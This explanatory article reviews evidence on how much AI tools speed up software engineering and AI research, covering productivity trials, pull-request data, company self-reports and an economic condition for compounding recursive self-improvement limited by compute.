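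In its February 2026 update, METR calls these results unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants did other work while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

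Their reluctance shows that they expected AI to help, though the first trial had shown that such expectations could be very wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), suggests they were partly right. AI sped up work by 6 percent overall, and by 12 percent on tasks where programmers had predicted it would save substantial time. The larger gain is still modest, but programmers may not have submitted the tasks that AI would have sped up most.

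### More changes, each taking longer

Observational studies lack random assignment but can follow more people for longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records that a software company shared on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging.

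| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request (lines) | 35 | 61 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but AI may not have caused all of that. The researchers also compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This gave a 1.46-fold increase. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level.

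Pull requests got larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones, which fits METR's result for mature projects. The company also set no limit on AI spending, and what it paid per pull request for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose more than tenfold. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

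AI-written pull requests also took 22 percent longer, from the first saved code to completion, than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. A company can therefore double the number of changes it completes while each one takes longer, just as it can release models more often without building any of them faster.

Much of the extra code written with AI tools never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 percent with autonomous agents. Software releases rose by only 30 percent. The number of new apps rose moderately on four app marketplaces, but total app use didn't increase.

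Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means AI is a poor replacement for the human part of the work. In the standard economic formula with that elasticity and equal weights on AI and human effort, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 percent if human effort stayed the same. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the calculation shows how a huge increase in code can produce a small increase in finished software.

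### Where the saved time goes

Suppose coding takes up 40 percent of a research cycle, from choosing an idea to having a usable result, and AI makes it five times faster. If nothing else changes, the cycle takes

0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68

of its former length, so it is 1/0.68 ≈ 1.47 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the cycle would be only 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

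The other 60 percent may also grow. Suppose a third of it is human review, and review takes a fifth longer, as it did for AI-written changes in the study by He and colleagues. The cycle then takes 0.72 of its old length, and the speed-up falls to 1.39. At the company they studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Reviewers can let changes wait or read them less carefully, and many began approving changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but it wouldn't reflect damage that appears more slowly, such as code that nobody understands.

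Even when AI writes the code, testing can take as long as before. A researcher who used to spend a day writing an experiment and a week running it would save less than a day. Somebody also has to decide what to build. A team that can produce ten prototypes in the time one used to take has more to choose between, and may pick something nobody wants. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports both problems at the company, where human code review is now a bottleneck and employees produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

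The calculation underestimates the time saved if AI also speeds up the later stages. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. A team can also run several projects at once, so its total output may grow more than the speed of any one project.

### The companies' own figures

According to Anthropic's records, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that the company merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure may be too low, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

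The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to time saved. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' output by 3.6 percent. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

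In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. If they overestimated in the same proportion as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times, though there is no particular reason to expect the same error from other people using better tools. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, also stresses that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

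METR asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. That difference makes sense if people use AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

In September 2026 both companies published broader claims. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few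 days. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents much more than they did. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on them rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. But spending doesn't measure how fast research goes, and it can rise simply because a new model is expensive. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

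### Good at reaching a target, less good at choosing one

AI does best on research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these results aren't speed-ups in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

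Anthropic also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the starting result and the best possible one, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

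Agents did worse without such a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished questions from two research projects to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that engineering and producing research that experts accept are separate skills.

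Anthropic's test of research judgement is evidence that models are improving, but it doesn't show that they choose next steps better than researchers do. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 64 percent of 129 moments from real work, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. In 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

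### Whether the gains compound

If better models speed up research, that research should produce still better models sooner. Writers often call this recursive self-improvement, though they disagree on how strong the effect must be to count. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no staff or computing power. Their condition is

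r × u × c > 1,

where

- r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little compute a given level of capability requires.
- u is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- c is the number of index points gained for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

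Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. In Epoch's data, c is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The condition therefore holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that a model one point better makes research more than about 15 percent more productive. At that threshold, each new point adds just enough research to produce another.

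They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assume gave researchers no help. If those 16 points produced the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point produced a gain of about 9 percent, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. By this estimate, one extra point eventually leads to another 0.56 of a point, which leads to another 0.32, and so on. This feedback would more than double the eventual effect of any outside improvement, but the successive gains would shrink toward zero.

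That conclusion is fragile. If the fourfold gain came entirely from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But if the true gain was less than fourfold, the average point was worth less than 9 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

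Anthropic makes the main argument that AI's speedup of AI research could compound. It says that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. It puts choosing a direction at less than 10 percent of the work. If choosing a direction took 5 percent of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, research would go 20 times faster.

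AI tools can't make AI research instant, because experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If researchers with better tools think of twice as many experiments, half the experiments may have to wait for chips. Nobody knows how far smarter researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and the one study Cunningham and colleagues cite on this was inconclusive. Better algorithms may also be worth using only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

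AI may also improve only part of the process, which would speed up progress temporarily. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step comes to need no compute, training still needs half the original amount, and any further savings must come from the other step. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

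Anthropic's employees disagree about how much human judgement still matters. One says humans have the ideas and models test them about ten times faster than before, while another thinks people's remaining advantage is seeing the bigger picture. If models also learn to choose good problems, the need for human judgement will no longer limit the speed of research, but research will still need chips.

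### The measurement that would decide it

The two sides make different predictions about the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the gains compound, that compute should fall faster with each stronger generation of models, even at a company whose staff and chips for experiments stay the same. If compute or judgement is the limit, researchers will write more code and propose more experiments, but the compute needed will fall no faster than before.

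Holding chips constant matters because companies also earn more money from better models and spend it on more chips. Progress could then speed up even if AI tools saved researchers no time.

The cleanest test would be to give randomly chosen research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but consider it expensive. Using AI agents as the extra labour would be cheaper. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. This would be cheaper still, but their answers might be no better calibrated than other self-reports.

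Outsiders can't yet do the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend running models for their own research, and only uncertain estimates of training compute since 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track such figures, including how much of their research budget goes to capital instead of labour. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, nearly all the evidence on automated AI research depends on what companies choose to release.

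METR's assessment of Anthropic, which accounted for training compute, came closest to the right test. But it covered only one company, and more chips for experiments could still explain part of the gain.
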